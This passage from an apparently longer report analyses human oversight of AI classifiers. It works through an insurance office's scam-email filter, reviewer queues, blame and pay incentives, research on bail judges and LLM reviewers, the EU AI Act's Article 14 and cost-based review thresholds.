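The formula assumes that emails arrive at random, that some checks take much longer than others, and that unfinished ones carry over to the next day. Suppose a check takes six minutes on average, so μ is 10. The wide filter flags 74 emails over an eight-hour day, so λ is 9.25 and the average wait is 74 minutes. If she could check an email in five minutes instead of six, the average wait would drop to 17 minutes. If she needed eight minutes, she could check only 60 emails a day, and the backlog would grow by 14 a day until someone stopped referring emails.

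The office could shorten the queue by referring only the doubtful flags. If the wide and narrow filters are the same program with two thresholds, it could delete the 46 emails that score above the higher threshold, deliver the 186 below the lower one, and refer the 28 in between, of which 12 are scams. The table compares this with referring every flag, assuming the same colleague and six-minute checks for both.

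| What the office refers | Checks a day | Average wait | Scams answered | Legitimate emails deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the wide filter's flags | 74 | 74 minutes | 8.7 | 2 |
| All the narrow filter's flags | 46 | 8 minutes | 20.1 | 0.4 |
| Only the emails in between | 28 | 3 minutes | 6.6 | 5.6 |

Referring only the emails in between lets fewer scams through than referring everything the wide filter flags, because the colleague can no longer clear the most obvious scams by mistake. But the office deletes 3 or 4 more legitimate emails a day. The comparison makes this option look somewhat better than it is, since emails with middling scores are probably harder to judge than the rest. Which of the three options is best depends on the cost of each kind of error.

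The office also has to decide what happens to an email while it waits. If the email stays in the clerk's inbox, she may answer a scam before the colleague reviews it. If the system holds it back, a real customer waits for a reply. With a 74-minute average wait, either problem could be worse than an occasional wrong decision, whereas a three-minute wait would rarely matter.

### Language models as reviewers

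Referring cases to another AI avoids the wait for a person, but an AI reviewer can reject good work. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, as reviewers of restaurant recommendations. In each of 19 tasks, an AI assistant recommended a restaurant that was supposed to meet several criteria, such as a low price and good service. Half of the recommendations were correct, and half failed exactly one criterion. The reviewer had to accept or reject each recommendation after seeing customer reviews, which always included evidence of any failure.

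The researchers varied the assistant's account of its work, from none to a step-by-step description of checking each criterion. The accounts came from templates and contained no new evidence. Detailed accounts made reviewers less trusting. When the customer reviews didn't identify the restaurant, a detailed account reduced missed errors from 1.4% to 0% but increased false alarms (rejections of correct recommendations) from 39% to 60%. Sensitivity hardly changed, so the reviewers mostly became more willing to reject recommendations.

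In 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, the detailed account prevents 7 misses and causes 105 extra false alarms. It is therefore worthwhile only if a miss costs more than 15 times as much as a false alarm. Most organisations hope that far less than half of their work is flawed. If only 10% were, the account would prevent 1.4 misses and cause 189 extra false alarms, so a miss would have to cost more than 135 times as much as a false alarm. If a person then had to check every rejection, the extra false alarms would also add to the queue that the AI reviewer was meant to shorten.

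False alarms rose from 58% to 96% for Alibaba's model when the account was most elaborate, but only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37% for two Anthropic models. Labelling each customer review with the restaurant's name reduced the Alibaba model's rate from 96% to 65%. An office could likewise attach the relevant sender and invoice number to each piece of evidence it passes on. It couldn't use that model's stated confidence to identify wrong rejections of recommendations, because the average was 94 out of 100 for those and 95 for correct acceptances.

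Chen and colleagues didn't give the same tasks to human reviewers, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would react to the accounts in the same way. The evidence of each error was also always visible. In a scam email it is usually hidden, and a convincing account of the checks might then lead an AI reviewer to miss more errors.

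## How blame, pay and reputation shape the response

When a clerk pays a fake invoice, the company loses the money. The clerk may lose a bonus or her manager's trust, or nothing at all if she can point out that the filter had passed the email. The response that suits her can therefore differ from the one that suits the company.

### The clerk's costs and the company's

Suppose the wide filter leaves an invoice unflagged, and the clerk notices that it gives new bank details. She accepts the output if she pays, and overrides it if she refuses. Let q be the probability, in her own view, that the filter is wrong and the invoice is a scam. Let W be the blame she expects for an error made with the filter (paying a scam it had passed), and A the blame for an error made against it (refusing a genuine invoice it had passed). If nobody blames her for being right, accepting is better for her when

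q × W < (1 − q) × A

or, rearranged, when q < A ÷ (W + A).

If an employee would be blamed equally for accepting a filter's wrong output and for overriding a correct one, she minimises blame by accepting whenever she thinks the filter is more likely to be right than wrong. But suppose her manager would mostly forgive the first error, because the filter made it too, and would be annoyed by the second, because she thought she knew better. If the first error brings 2 points of blame and the second brings 6, she accepts the output until she is 75% sure that it is wrong. Suppose the filter passes an invoice that she thinks has a 70% chance of being a scam. Paying it brings her 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points of blame on average and refusing it brings 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, so she pays an invoice that she believes is probably fake.

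The company's costs are very different. If paying a scam invoice loses the company $5,000 and refusing a genuine one costs it $100 in late fees, it would want the clerk to refuse whenever the chance of a scam is above about 2%. Between 2% and 75%, she would pay an invoice that the company would want her to refuse. Teaching her to recognise scams wouldn't fix this, because she already suspects the invoice.

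Referral narrows the gap. If she loses only 1 point, for seeming indecisive, when she asks the security desk, she refers any invoice she thinks has a 50% to 83% chance of being a scam and still pays those below 50%.

### Recommendations as cover for judges

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) provides good evidence from Kentucky bail judges that a recommendation can change decisions without adding information about the case. It studies a state law that took effect in June 2011. Before then, a court officer could tell the judge by phone whether a checklist algorithm rated a defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested as low, moderate or high. The law kept the ratings and added a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, which Albright calls lenient bail. High-risk defendants got no recommendation. A judge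 could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

If recommendations only inform judges, this one should have had no effect, because the ratings were already available. Albright's alternative is that a mistake costs a judge less when it matches the recommendation. In this model, a judge requires money bail when

chance of misconduct if released × blame for it > chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail × cost to the judge of jailing him

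Suppose money bail keeps half of defendants in jail and the judge loses 1 point for each person jailed, so requiring money bail loses the judge 0.5 points on average. If the blame for misconduct is 5 points, the judge requires money from anyone whose risk of misconduct is above 10%. If the recommendation reduces the blame to 4 points, the cut-off rises to 12.5%. Defendants with a risk between 10% and 12.5% now get lenient bail, although nobody has changed their mind about how risky they are.

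Albright compared about 131,000 cases from before and after the law, using high-risk defendants as the control group. Lenient decisions for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by 50%. Some of that rise may have come from the law also requiring officers to tell judges the rating, which had been optional. To estimate how often judges already used the ratings, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the rating changes but the recommendation doesn't. Comparing the jump in decisions there before and after the law suggested that judges had already been using the ratings in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other cases, Albright found that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants just under the high-risk cut-off.

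A second check used defendants who faced only minor charges and had no risk factors. Judges could have learned almost nothing new from these defendants' ratings, yet their rate of lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points.

This is strong evidence that recommendations affect judges' decisions, but weaker evidence that blame is the reason. Nobody measured how much blame the judges expected. They may have followed the recommendation because the legislature had written it into law, or because they took it as a sign of how lenient the state wanted them to be. About 90% of cases qualified for lenient bail under the new policy, and only 32% had received it before, so judges could easily see that the state wanted more leniency. Albright relies on anecdotes for the role of blame. Judges in New York, for instance, often said in court that they released people only because the law forced them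 to.

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a slightly different pressure, in which the decision-maker treats the recommendation as the default and is worse off for departing from it. In the clerk's formula, the recommendation lowers W in Albright's account and raises A in McLaughlin and Spiess's. Either change makes accepting more attractive, and the Kentucky data can't separate the two. An employer would need to tell them apart, because a promise not to punish overrides would lower A but leave staff with the protection from blame they get by agreeing.

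Recommendations can influence decisions even when they are wrong. Albright cites research on cases in which officials miscalculated the sentence recommended under American sentencing guidelines. Recommendations that were too high or too low still changed the sentences judges gave.

Researchers disagree about how much a machine protects people from blame. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), a laboratory experiment by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, people who delegated a decision to a machine escaped punishment more easily than those who delegated it to another person. This supports Meissner and Keding's idea that delegators treat AI advice as insurance. But Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch report in *Managerial advice-taking* that managers who want to share responsibility prefer a human adviser. The two results are compatible if managers don't realise how well a machine would protect them, or if handing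 over a decision shifts more blame than taking advice does. Survey experiments with three representative American samples found no support for the expected pattern of blame, whether or not a judge agreed with an algorithm. Judges may therefore overestimate how strongly the public would react.

Election campaigns give judges some reason to fear blame for overriding an algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges who had to win competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant, and their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards. If a judge releases someone against the algorithm's advice and that person commits a crime, an opponent can criticise both the release and the decision to override the algorithm.

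Misconduct before trial changed little, perhaps because judges become harsher before an election. They would then agree more often with advice to detain without giving the algorithm more weight or getting better at choosing whom to detain. This could explain why fewer overrides did little to reduce misconduct, even though Angelova and colleagues had earlier found that most judges' overrides made decisions worse.

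### When an evaluator can see the response

Managers can create the same pressure through pay. In a laboratory experiment by Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam, decision-makers doing a simple diagnostic task could follow an AI recommendation or use their own judgement. A manager then decided their bonus. Kremer's abstract in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Delegating Decisions and Blame to Humans and Machines* (2024) reports that managers blamed people for overriding the AI, even though the managers knew that overrides tended to be in their own interest. According to a press release on ResponseSource, people who departed from the advice got smaller bonuses even when their decision turned out better. As a result, decision-makers underused their own knowledge.

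The press release also says that decisions get worse with AI, while Kremer's abstract says only that organisations get less value from AI than they could. The abstract's claim is safer, because someone who sets aside her own knowledge to follow a fairly accurate program may still do better than she would have alone.

Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, found the opposite response to being watched. He hired 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market, to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories such as "bear" and "bicycle". The workers chose a category, then saw the recommendation of an AI they knew was right 85% of the time, and could switch if it differed from their answer. A personnel specialist would later score them, and 30% of them would be invited back at double the pay. For some workers, the specialist would see only their final accuracy. For the others, she or he would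 also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

| | Specialist sees accuracy only | Specialist also sees reliance on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers whose reliance was visible gave about one or two fewer correct answers in 50. They spent two seconds longer on their first choices, but those choices were no more accurate, and the workers got no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. When Almog randomly reversed 14% of the switches in the other group's results, the AI's help raised that group's accuracy by almost exactly as much as it had raised the visible group's.

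This happened even though the workers knew that the specialist had instructions to judge only how accurate they would be on the same task with the same AI. Telling them that the specialist already knew about their strong record made no difference. Each worker could also choose one quality to be praised in a public reference. The share who chose confidence in their own judgement rose from 12% to 26% when the reference would also mention their use of AI, which suggests they worried that using AI would make them look less confident in their own judgement.

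Workers did mark each other down for relying on the AI, as they had feared. Almog asked some of the workers he rehired to score other workers' profiles, and paid them extra for identifying accurate ones. Each percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about 1 point, and each percentage point of reliance on the AI lowered it by 0.36. In Almog's model, a worker should switch to the AI's answer if she is less than 85% sure of her own, but if she expects that penalty, the threshold falls to 49% (85% minus 36%). A worker who is 70% sure therefore keeps her answer, even though it is more likely to be wrong than the AI's.

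In a companion experiment, Almog (2025) found that people disregarded AI advice because of how they might look to others, even when their earnings didn't depend on it.

The clerk's formula can accommodate both experiments if it includes a penalty, R, for relying on the AI at all, whether or not the AI is right. She then accepts when

q × W + R < (1 − q) × A

When an evaluator can see how a worker responds to advice, the worker leans towards the response she thinks the evaluator prefers. Kremer's managers imposed a large penalty for wrongly overriding advice, while Almog's workers expected relying on it to hurt their reputation badly. Even a small reputational penalty can change a decision. If a clerk expects to lose 4 points for wrongly accepting a filter's advice, 4 for wrongly overriding it, and 1 for relying on it at all, she accepts only when she thinks the chance that the filter is wrong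 is below 37.5%. She therefore overrides advice that she thinks is 60% likely to be right. In Almog's model, accuracy falls whichever response the evaluator prefers, because the worker no longer considers only which answer is more likely to be correct.

The evaluators' preferences may have differed because the tasks were designed differently. Almog's workers gave their own answer first, so switching to the AI's answer meant visibly abandoning their own. Kremer's decision-makers started from the AI's recommendation, so overriding it was more conspicuous. The managers were also judging people who had gone against a system, while the specialist was deciding which of several workers to hire again. This explanation is plausible but untested, because neither experiment varied these features.

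Clerks in an insurance office may defer to the scam filter too much if the office logs only their overrides, and too little if it logs how often the filter changed their minds. Almog's more accurate group worked for an evaluator who saw only whether the final answers were right. The office could do the same if it eventually learns which emails were scams. When the right answer rarely becomes known, as with defendants whom a judge keeps in jail, an evaluator can judge little except how the person responded to the classifier.

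### Paying people to check

Even without blame, a worker may have little reason to examine an output. At a minute per email, a clerk would spend about three hours a day reading all the mail that the wide filter leaves unflagged, and would catch 3 more scams. If the company pays her by the number of emails she answers, she earns nothing for those three hours, although the company benefits from them.

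Linking a clerk's pay to results gives her a share of the benefit, but it can also make her follow the AI more. *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which almost 1,500 people estimated prices with an algorithm's help. They relied on the algorithm more when their pay depended on their own performance, or on doing better than others, than when it was fixed. That is useful where people unduly neglect a good algorithm, but it would be less useful for a clerk who already accepts everything.

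*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tested payments designed to discourage over-reliance on AI. Incentives that adjusted dynamically reduced over-reliance and improved the joint performance of people and AI. Static incentives led participants to pursue the reward at the expense of the task. A clerk paid a fixed sum for every override, for example, could earn more by overriding correct outputs.

### Lawsuits over AI advice

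Doctors also have to consider the risk of being sued. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the doctor acted as a reasonable doctor would have, and the patient's lawyer can compare the doctor's decision with a stored AI output. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer tested how potential jurors might reason in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). They asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose patient was harmed after an AI gave treatment advice. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. Doctors who rejected a recommendation for unusual care gained no similar advantage.

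Michael Bernstein, who led the X-ray pilot described earlier, and colleagues had mock jurors read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed (*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, 2025). About 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed, and 73% when an AI had flagged it and the radiologist had disagreed. In a version about lung cancer, 64% sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the cancer and 79% when the AI had flagged it.

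An AI that made the same mistake therefore gave the radiologist little or no protection compared with using no AI, but overriding a correct flag was clearly risky. Accepting a false alarm usually leads to an extra scan, which is much less likely to end in court, so a radiologist who worries about lawsuits has a reason to accept flags she thinks are wrong. Patients and hospitals pay for the extra scans. In the earlier pilot, radiologists ordered slightly fewer unnecessary scans when they believed nobody would keep the AI's results, which may reflect the same pressure. Mock jurors who read a short description are a limited guide to real trials, though, where expert witnesses can explain why a radiologist rejected a flag.

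### What Article 14 requires, and when

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

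None of these provisions covers how an employer should treat an overseer whose override turns out badly. The clerk who pays an invoice she thinks is probably fake already knows the filter makes mistakes, and she already has the power to refuse. An employer could give her everything Article 14 lists and still leave A three times as large as W.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as using a camera to identify someone in a crowd. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The rule doesn't cover systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates.

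The error rates that Edakoth and colleagues measured for the higher security range give a rough estimate of the effect of requiring two reviewers to agree on a match. One reviewer accepted 21% of the wrong matches and confirmed 67% of the genuine ones. If two such reviewers made independent errors, both would accept only about 4% of the wrong matches, but both would confirm only 45% of the genuine ones. In practice, a close lookalike that fools one person will often fool the other, so requiring agreement would prevent fewer wrong matches than this suggests. Each reviewer may also be less careful if they expect the other to take half the blame.

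These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, which include biometrics, hiring and law enforcement, and in August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Software that reads scans will therefore generally have until August 2028. An ordinary scam filter probably falls outside both groups, so the insurance company would decide for itself how much authority its clerks have and what happens when they use it.

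## Calculating the expected cost of each response

Whether the office should accept the wide filter's flags or refer them depends on what each kind of error costs. The expected cost of a response is calculated by multiplying the cost of each possible outcome by its probability or count and adding the results. The calculation starts from a cost matrix, a table of the costs for each combination of what the email is and what the clerk does with it. The costs used here are invented.

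| | Answer it | Delete it | Refer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam | €2,000 | €0 | €10, plus €2,000 if the colleague clears it |
| Legitimate email | €0 | €50 | €10, plus €50 if the colleague deletes it |

The €2,000 is an average, because some scams fail even when a clerk answers them and others empty an account. The matrix has no column for the filter's output because a flag costs nothing until someone acts on it or fails to act.

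### Pricing the running example

The table shows the cost of a day of 260 emails with the wide classifier. As before, the colleague recognises 95% of scams and clears 90% of legitimate mail.

| Response | Scams answered | Legitimate emails deleted | Reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every output | 6 × €2,000 = €12,000 | 20 × €50 = €1,000 | None | €13,000 |
| Ignore the filter and treat every email as genuine | 60 × €2,000 = €120,000 | None | None | €120,000 |
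| Ignore the filter, spot half the scams, wrongly delete 5% of legitimate mail | 30 × €2,000 = €60,000 | 10 × €50 = €500 | None | €60,500 |
| Refer every flag | 8.7 × €2,000 = €17,400 | 2 × €50 = €100 | 74 × €10 = €740 | €18,240 |
| Refer every email | 3 × €2,000 = €6,000 | 20 × €50 = €1,000 | 260 × €10 = €2,600 | €9,600 |
| Accept the flags and refer all unflagged mail | 0.3 × €2,000 = €600 | 38 × €50 = €1,900 | 186 × €10 = €1,860 | €4,360 |

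Referring all the flags costs €5,240 more than accepting them. The colleague rescues 18 legitimate emails, which saves €900, but she also lets through 2.7 real scams, which costs €5,400, and her time costs €740. If deleting a legitimate email costs b, referring the flags is cheaper only when 18b is more than €5,400 + €740, so b must be more than about €341.

The cheapest response is to send the colleague the mail that the filter passed, an option an office would probably miss if it used review only to check alarms. She catches 5.7 of the 6 missed scams, which saves €11,400. Her time costs the office €1,860, and the 18 legitimate emails she wrongly deletes cost it another €900.

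The €4,360 total depends on her recognising missed scams as easily as any others, which may be too generous. If she caught only half of them, the total would be €9,760. Reviewing the unflagged mail still costs less than accepting the filter's outputs as long as she catches more than 23% of the missed scams. Finding the staff may be a harder problem, since 186 checks a day at six minutes each take 18.6 hours.

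Accepting every output from the narrow classifier costs 18 × €2,000 + 4 × €50 = €36,200, nearly three times as much as accepting every output from the wide classifier. The narrow classifier would be better only if a deleted email cost more than €1,500.

In the office where only 1% of emails are scams, a clerk who spots half of them makes fewer errors by ignoring the filter, but accepting its outputs costs less. At these prices, her errors per 10,000 emails cost €69,500 if she accepts the outputs and €124,750 if she ignores them, because most of the filter's errors are cheap.

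### When staff respond differently

Few offices have staff who all respond in the same way. Suppose that emails arrive at random among the clerks, and that 70% of them go to clerks who accept every output, 10% to clerks who ignore the filter and treat everything as genuine, and 20% to clerks who refer every flag. The expected cost is then:

0.7 × €13,000 + 0.1 × €120,000 + 0.2 × €18,240 = €24,748

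The 10% of emails handled by clerks who ignore the filter account for €12,000 of this, nearly half. Persuading those clerks to accept the filter's outputs would save €10,700 a day. A better filter that missed 3 scams instead of 6, with the same false alarms, would save only about €5,300 a day, because it would not help with emails whose readers ignore the filter.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that clerks who ignore the filter cannot tell scams from legitimate mail on their own. If they spotted half the scams and wrongly deleted 5% of legitimate mail, the total expected cost would be about €18,800, and they would account for roughly a third of it. An office would need to measure how accurately these clerks sort mail without the filter before spending money on persuading them to follow it.

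### The probability at which to delete or refer

The calculations so far treat all flagged emails alike and all unflagged emails alike. A filter that scores each email allows finer decisions, provided the scores are calibrated, meaning that 3% of emails scored 3% are scams, and likewise for every other score. Let p be the probability that an email is a scam, as given by its score.

With no reviewer, answering the email costs 2,000p on average and deleting it costs 50(1 − p). Deleting is cheaper when:

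2,000p > 50(1 − p), or p > 50 ÷ 2,050 = 2.4%

This rule deletes an email with a score of 3%, even though it is almost certainly genuine, because letting a scam through costs 40 times as much as losing a genuine email.

Referring an email to a perfect reviewer costs €10, whatever the email is. Referring is cheaper than answering when 2,000p is more than 10, which means p is above 0.5%. It is cheaper than deleting when 50(1 − p) is more than 10, which means p is below 80%. The office should therefore refer every email with p between 0.5% and 80%.

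The colleague in the example isn't perfect. She clears 5% of scams and deletes 10% of legitimate emails, so referring an email to her costs:

10 + 0.05 × 2,000p + 0.10 × 50(1 − p) = 15 + 95p

Comparing this with 2,000p and with 50(1 − p) gives new limits of 15 ÷ 1,905, or 0.8%, and 35 ÷ 145, or 24%.

| | Answer | Refer | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | Below 2.4% | Never | Above 2.4% |
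| Perfect reviewer | Below 0.5% | 0.5% to 80% | Above 80% |
| Reviewer in the example | Below 0.8% | 0.8% to 24% | Above 24% |

Her mistakes narrow the band mainly by lowering its upper limit. Deleting an email that is 50% likely to be a scam costs €25 on average, while referring it costs €62.50, because there is a 2.5% chance that it is a scam and she clears it. The lower limit hardly moves, since most emails near it are genuine and her usual mistake with those costs only €50.

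These limits explain the results for the whole day. Of the emails that the wide filter flags, 73% are scams, well above 24%, so deleting them costs the office less than referring them. Deleting also costs less for the 28 emails with middling scores, of which 43% are scams. Referring only those 28 made sense when the aim was to shorten the queue, but at these prices it costs €13,760 a day, slightly more than accepting everything. Among unflagged emails, 3.2% are scams, which is inside the band.

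If review becomes too expensive, the band disappears. At 2.4%, answering and deleting both cost about €49, so even a perfect reviewer is worth consulting only if the review costs less than that. For the colleague in the example, the limit is about €41.

The thresholds also depend on how much money is at stake in each email. If the loss from paying a fake invoice equals its amount, an office with no reviewer should refuse a €200 invoice when the chance of fraud is above 20%, and a €50,000 invoice when it is above 0.1%. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, makes a related point about programs that read invoices and bank statements. Turning 1,250.00 into 12,500.00 is a much worse mistake than misreading a letter in a paragraph of text, but the usual error rates give the two much the same weight.

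### Automatic decisions with a review band

Several recent papers study systems that decide automatically when the classifier's score is high or low and send the cases in between to a person. Cui, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning*, simulated such a system for diagnosing heart disease, using records of 918 patients. Each manual review cost 1 unit, a false positive cost 4, 8 or 12, and a false negative cost between 2 and 10 times as much as a false positive. The researchers chose the two score thresholds that gave the lowest cost on one group of patients, then applied them to another group.

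The chosen policies sent many patients to human review, 28% to 43% when a false positive cost 4 units and 60% to 71% when it cost 12. The rule for a perfect reviewer shows why the shares were so high. When a false positive costs 4 units and a false negative costs 8, the rule refers patients whose predicted probability is between 12.5% and 75%. When the costs are 12 and 120 units, that range widens to between 0.8% and 92%.

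The simulation charged a fixed price per review and added no cost when a doctor got the answer wrong. Including the cost of doctors' errors would narrow the band of cases worth referring, as the colleague's errors do in the office example, so the simulated review rates are probably too high for a real clinic with the same prices.

Cui and colleagues focused mainly on confident mistakes. In one of their examples, two classifiers have the same accuracy, but one gives a negative case a score of 0.7 and the other gives it 0.8. Ordinary measures treat these as the same mistake, but if the system decides automatically above 0.75, a person reviews only the first. The researchers trained models to avoid such confident errors, and in the simulation these models had lower average costs than conventionally trained ones at every combination of prices they tried. An office that plans to review only uncertain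 cases therefore needs to know how confident a filter is when it is wrong, as well as how often it is wrong.

Other organisations start from the number of cases they can review. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) looks for the best pair of thresholds within such a limit, assuming calibrated scores and perfect reviewers. It measures results mainly by F1, which combines precision and recall. In simulations with 10,000 cases, where most scores were near 0 or 1, reviewing 20% of cases gave an F1 of about 0.93 at best, and each further review added less than the one before.

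They also applied the method to a real program that decides whether two database records refer to the same thing. F1 was above 0.985, with fewer than 3% of cases going to review. But they had no correct answers for these records, so they calculated F1 by assuming that the program's probabilities were right. An overconfident program would therefore score just as well.

With a limited number of reviews, the insurance office should start with emails that have about a 2.4% chance of being a scam and work outwards. A perfect reviewer saves it almost €39 on an email with a 2.4% chance, after the cost of the review, and €15 on one with a 50% chance. Muric and Minton show that the most useful cases to review are those with scores closest to 50% when every error counts equally, which isn't so for the office. They mention that organisations could weight errors by their cost, but leave this and imperfect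 reviewers to future work.

Lonkar does allow for imperfect reviewers, and treats choosing which cases to review as a balance between the errors left after automation, the cost of review and the number of reviews staff can manage. The paper has no data, but it proposes that an organisation record the machine errors reviewers correct, the machine errors they accept, the correct outputs they needlessly change, and the cases they pass on unresolved. The insurance office would need these counts to replace the invented 95% and 90% in its sums.

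### Setting a quality standard instead of prices

A manager who can't estimate the cost of an error may still know what error rate she would tolerate. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) presents a method based on that tolerable rate. In the systems it studies, one AI model writes an answer and a second scores it. If the score is too low, the first model revises its answer, up to ten times. The organisation has to decide what score an answer needs to be released without human review, and how many attempts to allow.

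The organisation first sets the highest error rate it will accept among released answers, say 5%, and the risk it will accept of approving a rule that exceeds this limit, say 10%. Experts then evaluate a sample of the answers that the candidate rules would release. For each rule, the organisation calculates the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were exactly 5%. If it is testing only one rule, 45 error-free answers are enough to approve it, because the chance of that at a 5% error rate is 0.95⁴⁵, just under 10%. If it is testing several, it needs stronger evidence for each, since one of them might pass by luck. The organisation adopts the approved rule that releases the most answers, or has people handle everything if no rule passes.

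Cho and Sun tested this on 8,495 questions about financial reports, using checked benchmark answers in place of the experts' judgments. With 1,000 evaluations, the method released an average of 2.5% of answers without review, and with 5,000 it released 24%. In both cases, about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. They also tried a rule that used no expert evaluations and released an answer whenever the second model gave high scores several times in a row. Depending on the score required, this rule either broke the 5% limit or released at most 1.3% of answers.

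The evaluations take a lot of expert time, though. If judging an answer takes an expert as long as producing one, an organisation would need about 20,700 further tasks to recover the time spent on 5,000 evaluations. In practice, judging is probably quicker. The closer a rule's error rate is to the limit, the more evaluations the method needs. In a test with synthetic data, it needed 600 when the error rate was 5 percentage points below the limit and 16,300 when it was 1 point below.

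An organisation that sets a quality standard still needs to consider costs. If the insurance office allowed up to 5% of delivered emails to be scams, the wide filter's unflagged mail would meet the standard, since 3.2% of it is scams. The office would deliver it all without review and lose €12,000 a day to the 6 scams, although reviewing that mail would save €8,640. The 5% limit suits an organisation whose errors are fairly cheap compared with its reviews.

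### Comparing a person, an AI and both together

A cost matrix can also help an organisation decide whether to use AI advice at all. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a paper whose authors include the Harvard statistician Kosuke Imai, compare three arrangements: a person alone, a person who sees the AI's recommendation, and the AI alone. They set the cost of a false negative at 1 and write ℓ for the relative cost of a false positive. The expected loss of an arrangement is then:

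share of cases that are false negatives + ℓ × share that are false positives

For the scam filter, ℓ is €50 ÷ €2,000, or 0.025.

The study applied this to bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. A false negative means releasing someone without cash bail who then misses court or gets arrested. A false positive means demanding cash from someone who would have come to court and avoided arrest without it. As in the earlier bail study, nobody can count the false positives, because the court never sees what those defendants would have done if released without cash bail.

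A randomised trial solves part of this problem. The court gave judges an algorithm's recommendation in a random selection of cases, so the share of defendants who would behave well if released should be the same with and without it. Suppose that share is 80%. Judges release defendants who then behave well in 62% of cases without the recommendation and 60% with it. They must therefore detain defendants who would have behaved well, the false positives, in 18% of cases without it and 20% with it. Nobody can check the 80% figure, but any other figure gives the same difference of 2 percentage points. The trial therefore measures the change in the false positive rate, but not the rate itself. This works only if the recommendation affects defendants solely through the judge's decision. It would fail if judges told defendants about the algorithm and some behaved differently as a result.

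The algorithm never decided a case alone, so its own performance is harder to establish. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate a best and a worst case for it. Judges who worked without the recommendation made these decisions:

| | Algorithm would release | Algorithm would demand cash |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released | 54.1% of cases | 20.7% |
| Judge demanded cash | 9.4% | 15.8% |

Where the judge and the algorithm agree, they make the same errors, so those cases don't affect the comparison. In the 20.7% of cases where only the judge released the defendant, the outcome is known. It is unknown in the 9.4% of cases where the algorithm would have released a defendant the judge detained.

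A rough calculation for violent crime shows that the range can still be informative. About 5% of all defendants had a new arrest for a violent crime. If the same rate holds among the 20.7%, the algorithm's errors in that group amount to about 19.7% of all cases and the judge's to 1%, a gap of nearly 19 points. The cases in doubt can move this gap by at most 9.4 points in either direction, so the algorithm alone would make about 9 to 28 more errors per 100 cases than the judge.

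Across 1,891 cases, seeing the recommendation made no detectable difference to the judges' error rate. The algorithm alone produced more false positives than the judges did. Which is preferable depends on ℓ, the cost of a false positive relative to that of a false negative. The judges were clearly better than the algorithm alone when ℓ was at least 0.35 for violent crime and at least 1.63 for missed court dates. At lower values the data were inconclusive, and the algorithm was not clearly better at any value from 0.01 to 100.

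This can be consistent with the earlier finding by Angelova and colleagues that most judges did worse than an algorithm, because they compared the two at the same release rate. In Dane County, following the algorithm would have meant cash bail in 36.5% of cases, while judges imposed it in 25.2%, so some of the algorithm's extra false positives come from its stricter threshold. An algorithm can rank defendants better than a judge does and still give worse recommendations if its threshold is too strict.

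The trial results are also interim and cover about 40% of the enrolled cases. The method counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would have misbehaved if released without it, even if requiring bail would not have prevented the misbehaviour.

The insurance office could run a similar trial by hiding the filter's warning on a random half of emails. It would eventually learn which answered emails were scams. Although it would not know which deleted emails were genuine, the same subtraction would give the difference in wrongly deleted mail between the two halves.

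### Costs missing from the matrix

Deleting all 260 emails would cost the office 200 × €50 = €10,000 a day, which is less than the €13,000 it loses by accepting the wide filter's outputs. No insurance company would delete all its email, so the price must be wrong. Losing one email might cost €50 on average, but a customer who gets no reply to three messages may take her business elsewhere, and a company that answers nobody would soon lose its customers. The matrix assigns the same cost to every deleted email, so it is useful only when deletions are fairly rare.

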